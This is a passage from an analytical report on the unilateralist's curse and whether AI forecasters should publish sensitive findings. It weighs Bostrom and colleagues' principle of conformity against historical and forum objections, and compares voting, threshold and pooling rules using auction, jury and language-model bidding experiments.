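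The case for restraint also does not assume that most forecasts are harmful. Under the threshold rule, a team that sees a large enough benefit should publish, even if the other four disagree. Bostrom and colleagues claim only a *prima facie* case for their principle, one that other considerations can outweigh. They accept that the principle would make matters worse if a group's members are already too reluctant to act alone. They expect it to be decisive only where the curse is stronger than that reluctance.

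## The case for publishing openly

People who favour open publication think that forecasters are already too reluctant to publish, so the principle of conformity would usually make matters worse. Much of their case is historical, and Bostrom and colleagues raised the main objection to the principle themselves. They imagined "backtesting" it on past cases and admitted it was not at all clear that the world would have been better off if everybody had followed it. Much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents who faced hostile contemporaries and institutions that tried to stop them.

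### Ellsberg and Galileo

The main example is Daniel Ellsberg, an American military analyst. In 1971 he gave the press the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War that revealed how hopeless the American military position was. Other people with clearance to read the documents could also have leaked them. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them, he would presumably have concluded that he should keep quiet.

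Ellsberg would probably have lost that vote heavily. On a page of his website headed *Nuclear Hero's "Crime" Was Making Us Safer*, he recalls telling a friend in 1969 about a study that revealed a lot of high-level lying. The friend, who had recently held a top secret clearance, said he should release it. Ellsberg writes that he never heard anyone else with that background suggest that.

When people risk punishment for speaking, their silence is much weaker evidence of what they think. A leaker could expect to lose a career and perhaps go to prison, so some of Ellsberg's colleagues may have thought the public should know and still done nothing. In the formal model, a team that stays silent thinks publication is harmful. Anyone who assumes the same of people who fear punishment will hold back from publishing too often.

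In their 2013 draft, Bostrom and colleagues also discussed Galileo, whom the Catholic Church ordered to give up the theory that the Earth moves around the Sun. Their principle seemed to imply that he should have obeyed, which they called "embarrassing for our argumentation". In a note they questioned whether the case fitted, because perhaps few other people could have done what Galileo did, and perhaps not everyone involved cared only about the common good. They left the example out of the 2016 paper.

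### Can the principle survive its history?

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the historical record may be misleading, because people are more likely to remember dissent that turned out well than dissent that turned out badly. The successes may have been rarer than the failures but more extreme.

This suggestion is plausible, but nobody has counted the cases, and it proves less than it seems to. The total effect matters, and a few enormous successes can outweigh many small failures. The costs of restraint are also easy to miss, because historians can't find a valuable discovery that its discoverer never mentioned. Rotblat's silence about the chain reaction, for example, is famous only because he later spoke about it.

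They also suggest that Ellsberg may have been imagining the wrong voters. The American public and opponents of the war elsewhere could not have leaked the papers, but many of them might have voted for the leak. If the vote includes them, the principle no longer requires Ellsberg to stay silent.

A wider vote might have supported Ellsberg, but in 1633 it would hardly have supported Galileo. Widening the vote also makes the principle easier to evade. The 2013 draft acknowledged that outsiders cannot vote on a secret without learning it, and proposed that the people who know it imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew it too. But a forecaster who is eager to publish can easily imagine that outsiders would agree. Each of the five teams could imagine outsiders voting differently and reach the same decision as before.

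The best reply in "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" is that other forces may have discouraged dissent so strongly that the curse did some good. If scholars in past centuries deferred too much to authority, a tendency to act alone would have brought them closer to the right amount of independence. The curse could then be real, and worth removing in other circumstances, even if it has benefited humanity overall.

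This reply is consistent, but it is a large concession, because it means nobody can know whether to follow the principle without first knowing how reluctant people already are. The 2013 draft compared fixing only one of the two biases to putting a nice new boot on the left foot while keeping an old moccasin on the right.

If all five teams in the five-team example underrate publishing by one unit and follow the naive rule, they release a harmful finding (V* = −1) about 11% of the time and withhold a beneficial one (V* = +1) 3% of the time. If they adopted the threshold of 1.1 that suits five unbiased teams, they would almost never release the harmful finding but would withhold the beneficial one 48% of the time. With equal numbers of both kinds, the average gain per finding would fall from 0.43 to 0.26.

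Bostrom and colleagues think scientists today may have little or no bias against acting alone, because they win prizes for originality and for being first. That is a reasonable guess about science in general, but forecasters who worry about AI risk may be different. The evidence on whether these forecasters already censor themselves too much comes later in this report.

The 2013 draft included another defence, which the authors later dropped, that humanity may just have been lucky. The many separate decisions to pursue new knowledge might amount to a single large bet on science, and an irrational bet can still win. If so, the good record of dissent is no reason to keep betting. But this defence could excuse almost any principle from almost any historical evidence.

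### A curse that is "mostly good"

Hornbein (2020) took these admissions much further in the LessWrong post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, arguing that the forces that discouraged dissent in the past are still strong. People conform by reflex and stay loyal to friends and tribes, and institutions punish dissenters with anything from prison to a lack of funding or promotion. Finding a better way to do something is also hard in itself. In Hornbein's view, a general principle of conformity would add another obstacle, when in most areas acting alone does far more good than harm.

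Hornbein's historical examples are weaker than the argument they are meant to support. Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, who rescued people from the Nazis and from slavery, opposed people with entirely different aims, rather than well-meaning colleagues who disagreed about how to help. Stanislav Petrov was the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. His example better supports restraint, because his achievement was to avoid passing on the alarm as genuine. Ignaz Semmelweis fits best, because he urged doctors to wash their hands to prevent deadly infections in maternity wards and many of his colleagues rejected the idea.

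Hornbein's more useful advice is that people who want someone to hold back should point to a specific harm rather than rely on a vague rule that reinforces the human tendency to defer.

Ellsberg did roughly this. According to the National Security Archive's *Brief for the United States (Secret Portion)*, a commentary on the government's secret court filing, he refused to leak the volumes about peace negotiations because he feared their release would give the Nixon administration an excuse to break off talks. He had also tried to release the study through Congress before he went to the newspapers, as he recounts in a memoir chapter reproduced in *Pentagon Papers*.

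The government made specific claims too, so others could check them. It told the Supreme Court that publishing eleven items would do irreparable damage. It also claimed that the negotiation volumes contained derogatory remarks about allies with troops in Vietnam. The National Security Archive found eight references to those allies in more than 1,000 pages, none of them derogatory. Government censors also deleted a supposedly dangerous footnote from one page of their own published edition but printed the identical note on another. The Archive (2011) judged the case for secrecy "exceedingly thin even in 1971". It is not neutral, since its purpose is to open up government records, but it printed the disputed passages so that readers could judge them.

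A general appeal to the curse gives critics nothing comparable to check. But people can't always identify a harm in advance, and sometimes describing it would cause it. Hornbein thought this mattered little for dangerous subjects such as weapons, because the harms are widely understood and well-meaning people acting alone are at most a minor factor. Yet Rotblat and the staff of *The Progressive* were well-meaning people with information about weapons. The effects of an AI forecast are also far less well understood than those of a bomb.

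One commenter under the post thought that acting alone is good "until it suddenly isn't". If the inventor of the machine gun had done nothing, somebody else would have invented it slightly later. But some new technologies could end human history, and a good record offers little comfort against that risk. Another commenter answered that people in every age could have said the same about their own time. That is true, but people living with nuclear weapons have better grounds for saying it than most.

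A different commenter objected that the cases of Galileo and Ellsberg do not test the principle, because it applies only to people who share an idea of the common good. The Church had different values from Galileo's modern admirers, and many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers exposed. This is probably the best answer to the historical objection, but it narrows the principle, which then does not apply to a forecaster who suspects that the others are keeping quiet for reasons of their own.

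Another reply was the compromise "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." People should form their own models of the world and resist pressure to agree, because agreement among people who think independently is much better evidence than agreement among followers. For important actions, though, they should combine their models. This advice is difficult for forecasters to apply because publishing is both how they test their thinking against other people's and the action that may do harm.

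### Epoch AI's case for openness

Epoch AI's 2022 reply to the worry about its work on scaling also included an argument for openness. The staff member who wrote it thought that more people should consider how publications can do harm, but that in AI safety "the pendulum has swung too far" towards caution. They argued that people working on safety would benefit from the best current guesses of those who had spent the most time on the subject.

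The argument for publishing openly depends on safety researchers learning something they badly needed, and on large companies learning little that would change their plans because they already had strong reasons to invest.

Later events mostly support the part about companies. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few months after Epoch AI's launch, and the boom that followed is far easier to explain by a product with millions of users than by a research institute's charts. But the boom also shows that companies, despite their huge incentives, had been investing only a fraction of what they could be persuaded to invest. An unusually persuasive chart might therefore have mattered more in 2022 than it would now.

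The claim about safety researchers also appears to have held up. The rush of new forecasts after METR's report on Anthropic shows that outsiders want these estimates and use them. It is much harder to establish whether the estimates improve their decisions.

Publishing a forecast that AI will arrive soon also reveals less than it once did. Toner (2025), in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, described how forecasts of human-level AI within two decades had gone from speculative to ordinary, with industry leaders and traditional sceptics now mostly expecting it within three to twenty years. An investor who has heard from every large AI company that AI will arrive soon learns little from another such forecast, though a new measurement can still come as a surprise.

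### Does secrecy protect bad arguments?

A 2019 forum post made a harsher accusation, calling the belief in imminent AI a scam. Its writer had been discussing an AI organisation that claimed that AI able to match people was probably less than 20 years away, that many of the reasons for thinking so were secret, and that revealing them would help somebody build it even sooner. A colleague of the writer called this a really good lie, because nobody could disprove it.

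The author did not think most of the people involved were consciously lying, but argued that money and status push forecasts towards early dates, and that secrecy removes the criticism that would normally correct them. In 1982, for example, the Japanese government launched the Fifth Generation project, an ambitious attempt to build AI, and many Americans feared that Japan was about to overtake their computer industry. The project fell far short of its goals. By 1992 some American computer scientists were saying privately that colleagues had perhaps exaggerated the threat to win government money.

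The author had also felt the pressure. A respected figure in the field had advised against writing publicly about the technical arguments, arguing that getting people to think them through might bring AI sooner. The author thought those arguments were poor, so following the advice would have meant withholding criticism of them.

Another forum writer wrote that many people who worried about AI had adopted short timelines because their leaders seemed frightened, while several of the leading organisations recommended keeping the reasons private. The writer compared this to passengers leaving a train at an unfamiliar station, who all follow the first person to walk off confidently, even if that person is guessing. People who cannot see the reasons for a conclusion can only copy it, and their agreement then looks like evidence that it is right.

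Defenders of secrecy answered that some questions of strategy are dangerous to debate in public. One, who worked in AI safety, gave the example of whether nuclear weapons were possible, which physicists had good reason to keep quiet about. If a forecaster expects AI soon because two existing technologies fit together well, explaining the forecast gives developers the idea of combining them.

Even a plan with no technical content can reveal information. The United States justified the Space Shuttle as a way to save money, but the figures did not support this. According to the same defender, Soviet officials concluded that the Shuttle must have a secret use and built a copy to be ready. It had no such use, but if it had, they might well have found it by asking themselves what the Americans knew.

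A further reply was that it is unfair to assume that people with secrets are lying. An honest researcher may be unable to explain why an idea is dangerous without revealing it, and if everybody made this assumption, that researcher would have to choose between publishing the idea and losing a good reputation.

Critics of secrecy had a partial solution: a forecaster can publish a full set of probabilities, say roughly how much of the reasoning is private, and explain the rest. A third person whom both sides trust can also review the private part and report how dangerous it is. These steps would protect most of the sensitive information. They would not satisfy a critic who wants to check the crucial step, but they make it hard to justify hiding a whole timeline when only one technical explanation is sensitive.

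One critic argued that the more likely a private forecast is to be wrong, the less dangerous it is to reveal, because developers would be acting on a mistake. Safety researchers also have a greater need for someone to correct such a forecast. Since most long-range forecasts are wrong, this favours disclosure. The argument is weaker for a trend analysis, which describes progress that has already happened and is more likely to be right.

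The 2019 post's author saw little merit in the case for AI arriving soon. Seven years later, Lifland and colleagues expect AI to replace human AI researchers during 2027. The people with private reasons for expecting AI soon turned out to be closer to the truth, but this doesn't vindicate their secrecy. An intelligent outsider took their warning for a scam, partly because they would not explain it.

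### Searching and releasing

The formula for the curse also describes a situation in which independent action is a blessing. Nakajima (2026), in *The Shared Discovery Paradox*, imagines sixteen boxes, one of which contains a jackpot. Eight searchers each receive a clue that names the right box 20% of the time, and each may open one box. If they all follow their own clues, the group misses the jackpot only if every clue is wrong, so its chance of success is

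1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − 0.8^8 = 83.2%

The left-hand side is the formula for P in the unilateralist's curse, but p is now the chance that a given searcher is right, so the formula gives the chance that at least one searcher is right.

Suppose the searchers pool their clues and all open the box with the most votes. That box is the right one 38.3% of the time. Each searcher is almost twice as likely to be right as before, but the group is less than half as likely to succeed, because all eight open the same box. They would do better to ignore the clues and open eight different boxes, which would succeed half the time.

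A little conformity also lowers the group's chance of success. If one searcher abandons a private clue and follows the majority, that chance falls from 83.2% to 79.1%, and it keeps falling with each additional searcher who does the same. At least one person already has a clue pointing to the most popular box, so a searcher who switches to it adds nothing and may leave another box unopened.

Searchers do best when they share information but search different boxes. A coordinator who sees all the clues and sends the searchers to the eight most likely boxes succeeds 85.9% of the time. Nakajima advises sharing evidence and diversifying actions. For forecasters, that supports publishing data and methods while different groups pursue different approaches.

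Independent search loses much of its advantage when people copy one another. The group's chance of success drops to 65.5% if each searcher has a 50% chance of repeating a single common clue, and to 26.2% if that chance is 95%. Forecasters copy in the same way when they adopt the timeline of a leader whose reasons are secret.

In Nakajima's model, opening a wrong box does no harm, which is the crucial difference from the unilateralist's curse. Searchers who follow their own clues open an average of about 5.3 wrong boxes in total, compared with 0.6 if they all open the most popular box. If each wrong box did even a tenth as much harm as the jackpot does good, the group would do slightly better if everyone opened the same box.

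Publishing a forecast resembles a search when readers can easily discard the bad attempts. Suppose eight forecasters use different methods to find out whether AI progress has sped up. Most of the methods may be poor, but other researchers can criticise those and move on, as Naam did with the charts he thought misleading. If one method detects a real change a year early, everybody can use the warning. A rule that kept each estimate private until most forecasters agreed would withhold that early warning.

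Publishing a forecast is like releasing something hazardous when the harm comes from a finding that is correct and useful to the wrong people, such as an accurate explanation of what is limiting AI progress. Readers can't prevent that harm by checking the work, because the finding is correct.

The five teams are closer to this second situation. They all have the same true finding, so their search for it is over, and the other four learn nothing from the fifth team's publication. Readers may still begin a new search, and could find a flaw in the analysis or a policy that none of the teams had considered. The value of that search depends on how many capable people did not already know about the finding.

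Many documents contain both kinds of material. METR's report on Anthropic gave other forecasters a conclusion to test and build on. Anthropic's redactions may well have kept useful methods from competitors, but they also meant that outsiders had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

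## The case for deciding jointly: consultation, voting and deference

On the remaining view, forecasters should keep forming their own opinions, but when releasing a finding could do serious harm, everybody who could release it should decide jointly or leave the decision to someone they all accept. Bostrom and colleagues sum up one version of this view with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought".

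One statistical reason for the separation is that a majority vote does well only if the teams' errors are independent, so teams need to keep their own opinions even when they disagree with the others. If four of the five teams adopted the fifth team's opinion before voting, the group would wrongly release a finding with V* = −1 16% of the time rather than 3%.

The principle of conformity does not specify how people should become less likely to act alone. Bostrom and colleagues describe three models: teams can share their reasoning until they agree, each team can adjust its own estimate to allow for the curse, or each can keep its estimate and let the group decide. These models need very different amounts of communication, which matters when the information being discussed is secret.

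### Sharing the reasoning

The obvious first step is for the teams to talk, which works best when they disagree because they know different things. One team may have learned that a ministry is waiting for this kind of warning, while another may have heard that a company wants an excuse to cut its safety testing. Sharing these facts should resolve some of the disagreement.

In theory, consultation should remove all disagreement. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions, and who all know one another's conclusions, cannot disagree. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that this helps much in practice, mainly because real people start from different assumptions. They also note that people often still disagree about whether a project is worthwhile after a thorough briefing and a long discussion. This seems especially likely for forecasts.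 All five teams already have the same data on AI progress, but they disagree about how investors and governments would react to a published forecast, which the data cannot settle.

### Adjusting one's own estimate

A team can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. A rational bidder for an oil field considers what the oil would be worth if the bid won. A forecaster can likewise work out what publication would be worth if their own estimate of its value were the highest, and the threshold rule follows from the answer.

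Suppose that the true values of findings and the teams' errors both follow a standard normal distribution. A team should first halve its estimate, because high estimates come partly from high true values and partly from large positive errors. When the two vary equally, half the estimate is the best guess of V*. A team with an estimate of 0.8 therefore expects publication to be worth 0.4, and it should publish if no other team has the finding.

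When four other teams have it too, the team should decide as if they were all silent, since only then does its choice matter. Their silence is bad news about the finding, because it means that all four estimates fell below the bar for publishing. Call this bar T. For a team whose own estimate is x, the weight to give each possible true value v is proportional to

f(v) × f(x − v) × F(T − v)^4

Here f is the height of the bell curve, and F is the chance that an error is at or below a given level. The first term reflects how common findings of value v are, the second reflects how well v fits the team's own estimate, and the third reflects how likely the other four teams' estimates are to fall below the bar if the true value is v. The average of v under these weights is the expected value of publishing when nobody else would. The team should publish only if this average is above zero.

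With five teams and a threshold of 1.1, the average value of publication for the team that estimated 0.8 is about −0.1, so that team should not publish. The best threshold is the one at which a team whose estimate exactly matches it expects publication to have zero net value. This gives the thresholds quoted earlier, such as 0.54 for two teams and about 1.1 for five. Bostrom and colleagues reach the same threshold in their 2013 draft by finding the value of T that maximizes the group's expected gain.

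The calculation assumes that the other teams use the bar too. If they follow the naive rule instead, their decision not to publish is much stronger evidence against publishing, and the team should publish only if its own estimate exceeds about 3.3.

The bar also depends on how many teams hold the finding, which forecasters often have to guess. Suppose each of the five teams thinks that only one other team has it, and so uses a bar of 0.54. At least one will then release a finding with V* = −1 about 27% of the time, rather than 8%. Conversely, a team that is alone with a finding worth +1 but thinks four others have it will withhold it about 55% of the time, compared with 16% for a naive team.

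Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can follow this procedure exactly, because human reasoning is limited and the value of an action rarely comes as a single number. A rough version may still be usable. The unit in the model is the size of a typical error, so a bar of 1.1 means that the apparent benefit should be slightly larger than the amount by which people usually misjudge such benefits. Forecasters who have little idea how readers will react should assume that the typical error is large.

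### Keeping the belief and giving up the decision

The third model relies less on people's reasoning and more on their self-control. A team may still believe that the others are wrong, but it lets them decide. Almost any rule that gives the decision to one person or group will lift the curse. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly rule, under which the tallest person able to act decides and everybody else holds back. Height has nothing to do with judgment, so the tallest person's estimate is no more likely to be too high than too low. The rule gives no protection if that person judges badly, and hardly anyone would accept it.

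They suggest three more serious norms. One is to follow existing institutions, such as laws or customs, wherever doing so would lift the curse. This norm is easy to adopt because people already respect many of these institutions. Even informal arrangements can work, such as scientific journals screening dangerous papers. But national laws can recreate the problem on a larger scale, because the country most favourable to an action is the one most likely to allow it. Forecasters will also usually find that they have no existing institution to follow.

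Another norm is to promote a majority vote among those who could act, accept the result and encourage others to do the same. One wild opinion has little effect on such a vote. In the experiments in *Flip a coin or vote*, simple majority voting performed better than the theoretically best rule. People were also often unwilling to take part under the more efficient rules. A team eager to publish has a similar reason to avoid a vote it expects to lose.

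The last norm is for teams that cannot communicate. Each team imagines a majority vote and publishes only if it thinks the vote would favour publication. This works if teams can predict one another's views accurately. Bostrom and colleagues think it would still help somewhat if they can't, provided the teams keenest to publish realise they are unusually keen.

That condition is hard to meet. In the model, a team that knows only its own favourable estimate should expect most of the others to be favourable too, since its estimate is evidence that the finding is beneficial. It therefore imagines a majority voting to publish, and acts as it would under the naive rule. An imagined vote only restrains a team that knows something else, such as what the others said about similar findings in the past.

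A team can have good reason to follow a vote it disagrees with. In their draft, Bostrom and colleagues compare such deference to the philosopher Joseph Raz's defence of legal authority. Raz argues that people should normally accept an authority if they would act better on the reasons they already have by obeying it than by following their own judgment. All five teams want to publish beneficial findings and withhold harmful ones, and over many findings they do this better by voting. The fifth team can accept this argument without conceding that the other four are right about this finding.

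### How the rules compare

The table shows what would happen if all five teams followed each rule. The last column assumes equal numbers of findings worth +1 and −1, so someone who always knew V* would gain an average of 0.50 per finding.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful finding (V* = −1) comes out | Chance that a beneficial finding (V* = +1) comes out | Average gain per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
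| Naive rule | 57.8% | almost 100% | 0.21 |
| One chosen team decides | 16% | 84% | 0.34 |
| Threshold rule | 8% | 95% | 0.43 |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% | 0.47 |
| Pooled estimates | 1% | 99% | 0.49 |

In pooling, the teams average their estimates and publish if the result is above zero. Pooling performs best because it uses the size of each team's estimate, while a vote counts only whether the estimate is above or below zero. The threshold rule achieves about four-fifths of pooling's improvement without any communication. This is a strong advantage when the finding is secret, provided the teams know roughly how many of them there are.

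Pooling is also the rule most easily ruined by one bad estimate. If one team overrated every finding by ten units, the average would favour releasing a finding with V* = −1 nearly 99% of the time, while a majority vote would release it only 12% of the time. Real groups of forecasters may well include an enthusiast, or someone who exaggerates to move the average, so voting is probably safer.

None of these rules binds a team that refuses to join. If four teams accept the vote and the fifth publishes whatever it judges worth publishing, the chance that the harmful finding comes out rises from 3% to 17%. With two such teams, it is about 30%. That is still much lower than the 58% when all five decide alone, so an agreement can be worth making even if some teams don't sign it.

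### Asking without telling

The five teams could vote safely because they all had the finding already, but real forecasters seldom know who else has it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that sharing information may itself be the act in dispute, and this applies to a trend in public data. If one team asks another whether it has noticed that AI progress is speeding up, it tells that team where to look, and a team that had not noticed can now publish too. Under the naive rule, if the five teams consulted five new ones and all ten then decided separately, the chance that a finding with V* = −1 is published would rise from 58% to 82%.

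A team can reduce this risk by describing the finding only in general terms, or by consulting one or two people who do not want to publish it. But an adviser who hears only that a finding concerns the pace of AI cannot judge how surprising or useful it would be, and a small circle of trusted people may share the forecaster's outlook. One forum commenter recalled that friends had judged a text good and safe to publish, but strangers had reacted in the opposite way. The same commenter described working on a problem so specialised that only three other people could follow the reasoning. One was dead, one did not answer emails, and the third seemed to hold a plainly mistaken view.

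Cryptography offers a partial solution to the problem. The forum writer niplav and a co-author sketched a registry for dangerous findings. A researcher would write a description of the finding and send the registry only a hash, a short code computed from the description that does not reveal its contents. If somebody else later published the finding, the researcher could produce the description, prove that it matched the hash, and collect a reward for having kept quiet. The reward would be larger for more dangerous findings and longer silences. The registry would also show how many people had found the same thing independently.

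The registry would reveal this too late to help the five teams. Two teams that describe the same finding in different words will produce unrelated codes, so the registry cannot match their findings while they are still secret. Paying for silence also gives people a reason to look for dangerous findings, as the proposal acknowledges. The name "Bad I.D.E.A." reflects the proposal's judgment that the drawbacks probably outweigh the benefits in biology, though it expects the reverse for research that makes AI more capable.

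### Who should vote?

If only the people who could publish get a vote, it is usually fairly clear who the voters are. But Bostrom and colleagues give reasons to include other people. Suppose that two of the three agents who could take an action favour it, while almost all of the millions it would affect think it harmful. It seems wrong for two people to outvote millions. A forecast that intensifies a race between AI companies could affect practically everyone. As with the Pentagon Papers, though, most of those people could not vote without learning the secret, so someone who already knew it would have to imagine how they would vote.

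The group of possible publishers may also be biased, because some people who could have joined it chose not to, believing the work harmful. For example, someone who thinks that analysing AI trends mostly helps AI companies will probably choose another career, and will then have no vote on whether to release a trend analysis. A forecasting group could correct for some of this bias by giving votes to a few outsiders who are sceptical of its work, if it trusts them to keep a secret.

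There is also an argument for excluding some people from a joint decision. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries that could each alter the world's climate. Four agree to respect a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to act whatever the result. It seems unfair for the fifth country to influence the others without giving up any of its own freedom, and excluding it might encourage countries to accept such votes. But exclusion would not stop the fifth country from acting, and excluding a forecaster from a vote would not stop them from publishing on their own website.

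A more basic objection is that joint decisions can give power to the wrong people. In their draft, Bostrom and colleagues use the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, any one of whom could destroy it by leaving. Society is better off if the bosses find it hard to act together. A group of forecasters who vote on what the public may learn about AI is far less sinister, but outsiders could reasonably ask what gives the group the right to decide. The worry becomes serious if the group includes AI companies, which might want to withhold some findings for commercial reasons and could call this responsible restraint.

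### Whether people make the adjustment unaided

If people naturally allowed for the curse, forecasters would have little need for votes or explicit rules. No experiment on the unilateralist's curse itself seems to have been published, either with people or with language models. The closest evidence comes from auctions, where bidders must make the same kind of adjustment.

Kagel and Levin (2001), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, survey auction experiments. In the standard design, the experimenters pick an item's value at random. Each bidder sees a private estimate of that value, which may be too high or too low by up to a known amount. The highest bidder pays the bid and receives the item's value. Everybody then sees all the bids, all the estimates and the true value, giving them a chance to learn before the next auction begins.

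A bidder who wins by having the highest private estimate needs to bid well below it. Just to break even on average, the bid must be lower than the estimate by 60% of the largest possible error with four bidders, and by 75% with seven. Inexperienced bidders did not reduce their bids nearly enough. Over their first nine auctions, the winners lost an average of $2.57, where fully rational bidders would have gained $1.90. The winner made a profit in only 17% of the auctions, and 40% of the bidders went bankrupt. Overbidding was widespread, as 59% of all bids and 82% of the highest ones were too high to be profitable on average.

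People were particularly bad at allowing for the size of the group. Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars to groups of between 4 and 26 bidders, and the size of the group had no significant effect on how much individuals bid. In another type of auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, rational bidders should bid less when there are more of them, but real bidders did not. A forecaster who makes the same mistake will apply the same standard for publishing a finding no matter how many others have it.

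Economists suggested explanations for the winner's curse that were more flattering to bidders. One was that bidders could gamble freely because they could not lose more than the money they started with. Lind and Plott tested this by making bidders work off their debts with jobs such as photocopying, and still found the curse. Another was that people enjoy winning. Holt and Sherman ruled this out with a game in which people make offers for a company whose value only the owner knows. Depending on the range of possible values, the mistake behind the curse should lead people to offer too much or too little. *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) reports that it did both, and enjoyment of winning cannot explain the low offers.

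The company game also illustrates the mistake. Suppose a company is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 to its owner, and is worth 50% more to the buyer. A buyer whose offer of $60 is accepted loses $15 on average, because the owner accepts only if the company is worth less than $60 to them. Such companies are worth an average of $30 to their owners and $45 to the buyer. The offer may look sensible because the company is worth $75 to the buyer on average before the owner responds. Buyers overlook what the owner's acceptance would imply about the company's value, much as a naive forecaster overlooks what it means that nobody else has published.

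In *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (2009), Charness and Levin reduced this game to one player and removed the need to calculate probabilities. People still made the mistake, which suggests that it comes from limits in their reasoning rather than false beliefs about other players. Cohen and Li cite a later experiment that supports this conclusion, in which people bid against computers that copied the bidders' own past behaviour.

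Experience helps bidders avoid the winner's curse, but they learn slowly and the learning transfers poorly to new settings. Construction managers who bid for contracts as part of their jobs did no better in the laboratory than students. According to Cohen and Li, the curse fades only among bidders with a great deal of practice at the task. Even the practised bidders whom Kagel and Levin studied lost money again in groups of six or seven, as described earlier. Forecasters have much less chance to learn, because they rarely hold a sensitive finding and nobody shows them its true value afterwards.

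Sharing information did help bidders. Kagel and Levin (1986), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, ran some auctions in which they told every bidder the lowest of the private numbers. If bidders were rational, this should have raised the seller's revenue by $1.78 in groups of six or seven. Revenue instead fell by $1.79, apparently because the most optimistic bidders realised they had been too optimistic. The equivalent in the five-team example would be showing every team the most pessimistic team's estimate before anyone decides. The teams would share only one number, which need not reveal anything about the finding to outsiders.

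Other evidence suggests that people can sometimes reason correctly about when their choice matters. In one auction experiment, the price fell in steps until somebody accepted it, so it was obvious to bidders that nobody else had accepted yet. They corrected for the winner's curse better in this format than in an equivalent auction with sealed bids. A forecaster is in a similar position when they see that a finding has been in public data for months and nobody has announced it, though others may have missed it.

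Juries provide a test of the veto case, in which any one member can block the outcome. If conviction needs a unanimous vote, a juror's vote matters only when all the others have voted to convict. Their votes are evidence of guilt, so a juror who privately leans towards innocence may have reason to convict anyway. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested this with groups of three and six people who each had a private clue. Under the unanimity rule, many voted to convict against their own clue, roughly as the theory predicted. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries, describes the general finding as real but weaker than predicted.

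So people can make the adjustment, at least in simple settings, but they often adjust too little. Theory had also predicted that unanimous juries would convict more innocent defendants than majority juries, because jurors would overcorrect for the power of a single vote to block a conviction. In their jury experiments, Guarnaschelli and colleagues found that unanimous juries convicted fewer. A group that adopts a rule because it works well in theory should therefore check how its members behave under it.

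Language models make the same mistake in auctions. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had copies of five models bid against one another for an item worth the same to all of them. As in the experiments with people, each bidder saw only a noisy private number. All five models made substantial errors. In auctions where the winner paid its own bid, GPT-4o's bids missed the theoretical ideal by about 60% on average.

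GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, bid within about 1% of the theoretical ideal when each bidder knew what the item was worth to it. When bidders had to infer the value, its bids were off by 30% in auctions where the winner paid the full bid. Its general skill at strategy did not lead it to account for what being the highest bidder implies about its estimate. These models are all well behind the best ones available in late 2026, which may do better. Until those are tested, a forecaster who asks a model whether to publish should also tell it how many others could.

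## Whether AI forecasts fit the assumptions of the model

Every percentage so far comes from a model in which the teams make independent mistakes, it doesn't matter which team publishes, later releases change nothing after the first, and everyone cares only about the common good. AI forecasters depart from each assumption to some degree. Some departures make the curse milder, and others weaken the remedies for it.

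### Forecasters share their mistakes

Much AI forecasting rests on a few sources. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* calls METR's time-horizon benchmark the main input to the timelines behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that reached millions of people, including the Vice President of the United States. One of the scenario's authors has disputed this, writing that the group had formed its views and mostly finished the text before METR published its graph. But the AI Futures Project's timelines model does depend on time horizons. METR (2026) warned that the model is highly sensitive to how sharply growth in time horizons will accelerate, on which there is little data. Forecasters who use the model therefore also adopt its guess about that acceleration.

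Forecasters also borrow from other people. In October 2022, 91 readers of two forums answered a survey about whose timelines they deferred to. According to *Deference on AI timelines*, the two most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as common as any other. The organisers grouped Cotra with two of the next most popular names, Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. Anyone could take part, so the sample was probably not representative. Some who named themselves may also have been less independent than they thought. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* suggests honest ways to describe a forecast, such as saying that you put your own numbers into somebody else's framework after half an hour's thought.

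All this is about when AI will arrive, but the errors in the model are about the value of publishing. Two teams can trust the same chart and still disagree about how a ministry would react to it. Nobody seems to have measured how closely forecasters agree about whether to publish. But people who read the same forums and work in the same few organisations probably pick up similar views about AI races and investors.

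Suppose, then, that the teams share half the variance of their errors. Each team's error combines a common part, s, which is the same for all five, and a private part, e, which differs from team to team:

d = (s + e) / √2

Both parts follow a standard normal distribution, and dividing by √2 keeps the typical error as large as before. A team wrongly publishes a finding with V* = −1 if its error exceeds 1, which means that s + e exceeds √2, or about 1.41. For a given s, the chance that all five teams stay silent is F(1.41 − s)^5. If s is zero, the chance that at least one team publishes is 34%. If s is +1, because something has made the whole field too keen on publishing, the chance rises to 87%, and if s is −1, it drops to 4%. The average over all values of s is 41%, compared with 58% when the errors are independent.

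| How much of the error variance the teams share | Chance that at least one of five naive teams publishes (V* = −1) | Chance that a majority votes to publish | Chance that the average estimate favours publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 3% | 1% |
| Half | 41% | 11% | 10% |
| All | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Shared errors make the curse milder because the teams have fewer separate chances to make a large mistake. If twenty teams share half the variance in their errors, the harmful finding is published 65% of the time, compared with 97% if their errors are independent. But shared errors also make voting and pooling less useful, because these methods can only cancel the part of the errors that teams don't share. Even a thousand such teams would wrongly vote to publish about 8% of the time.

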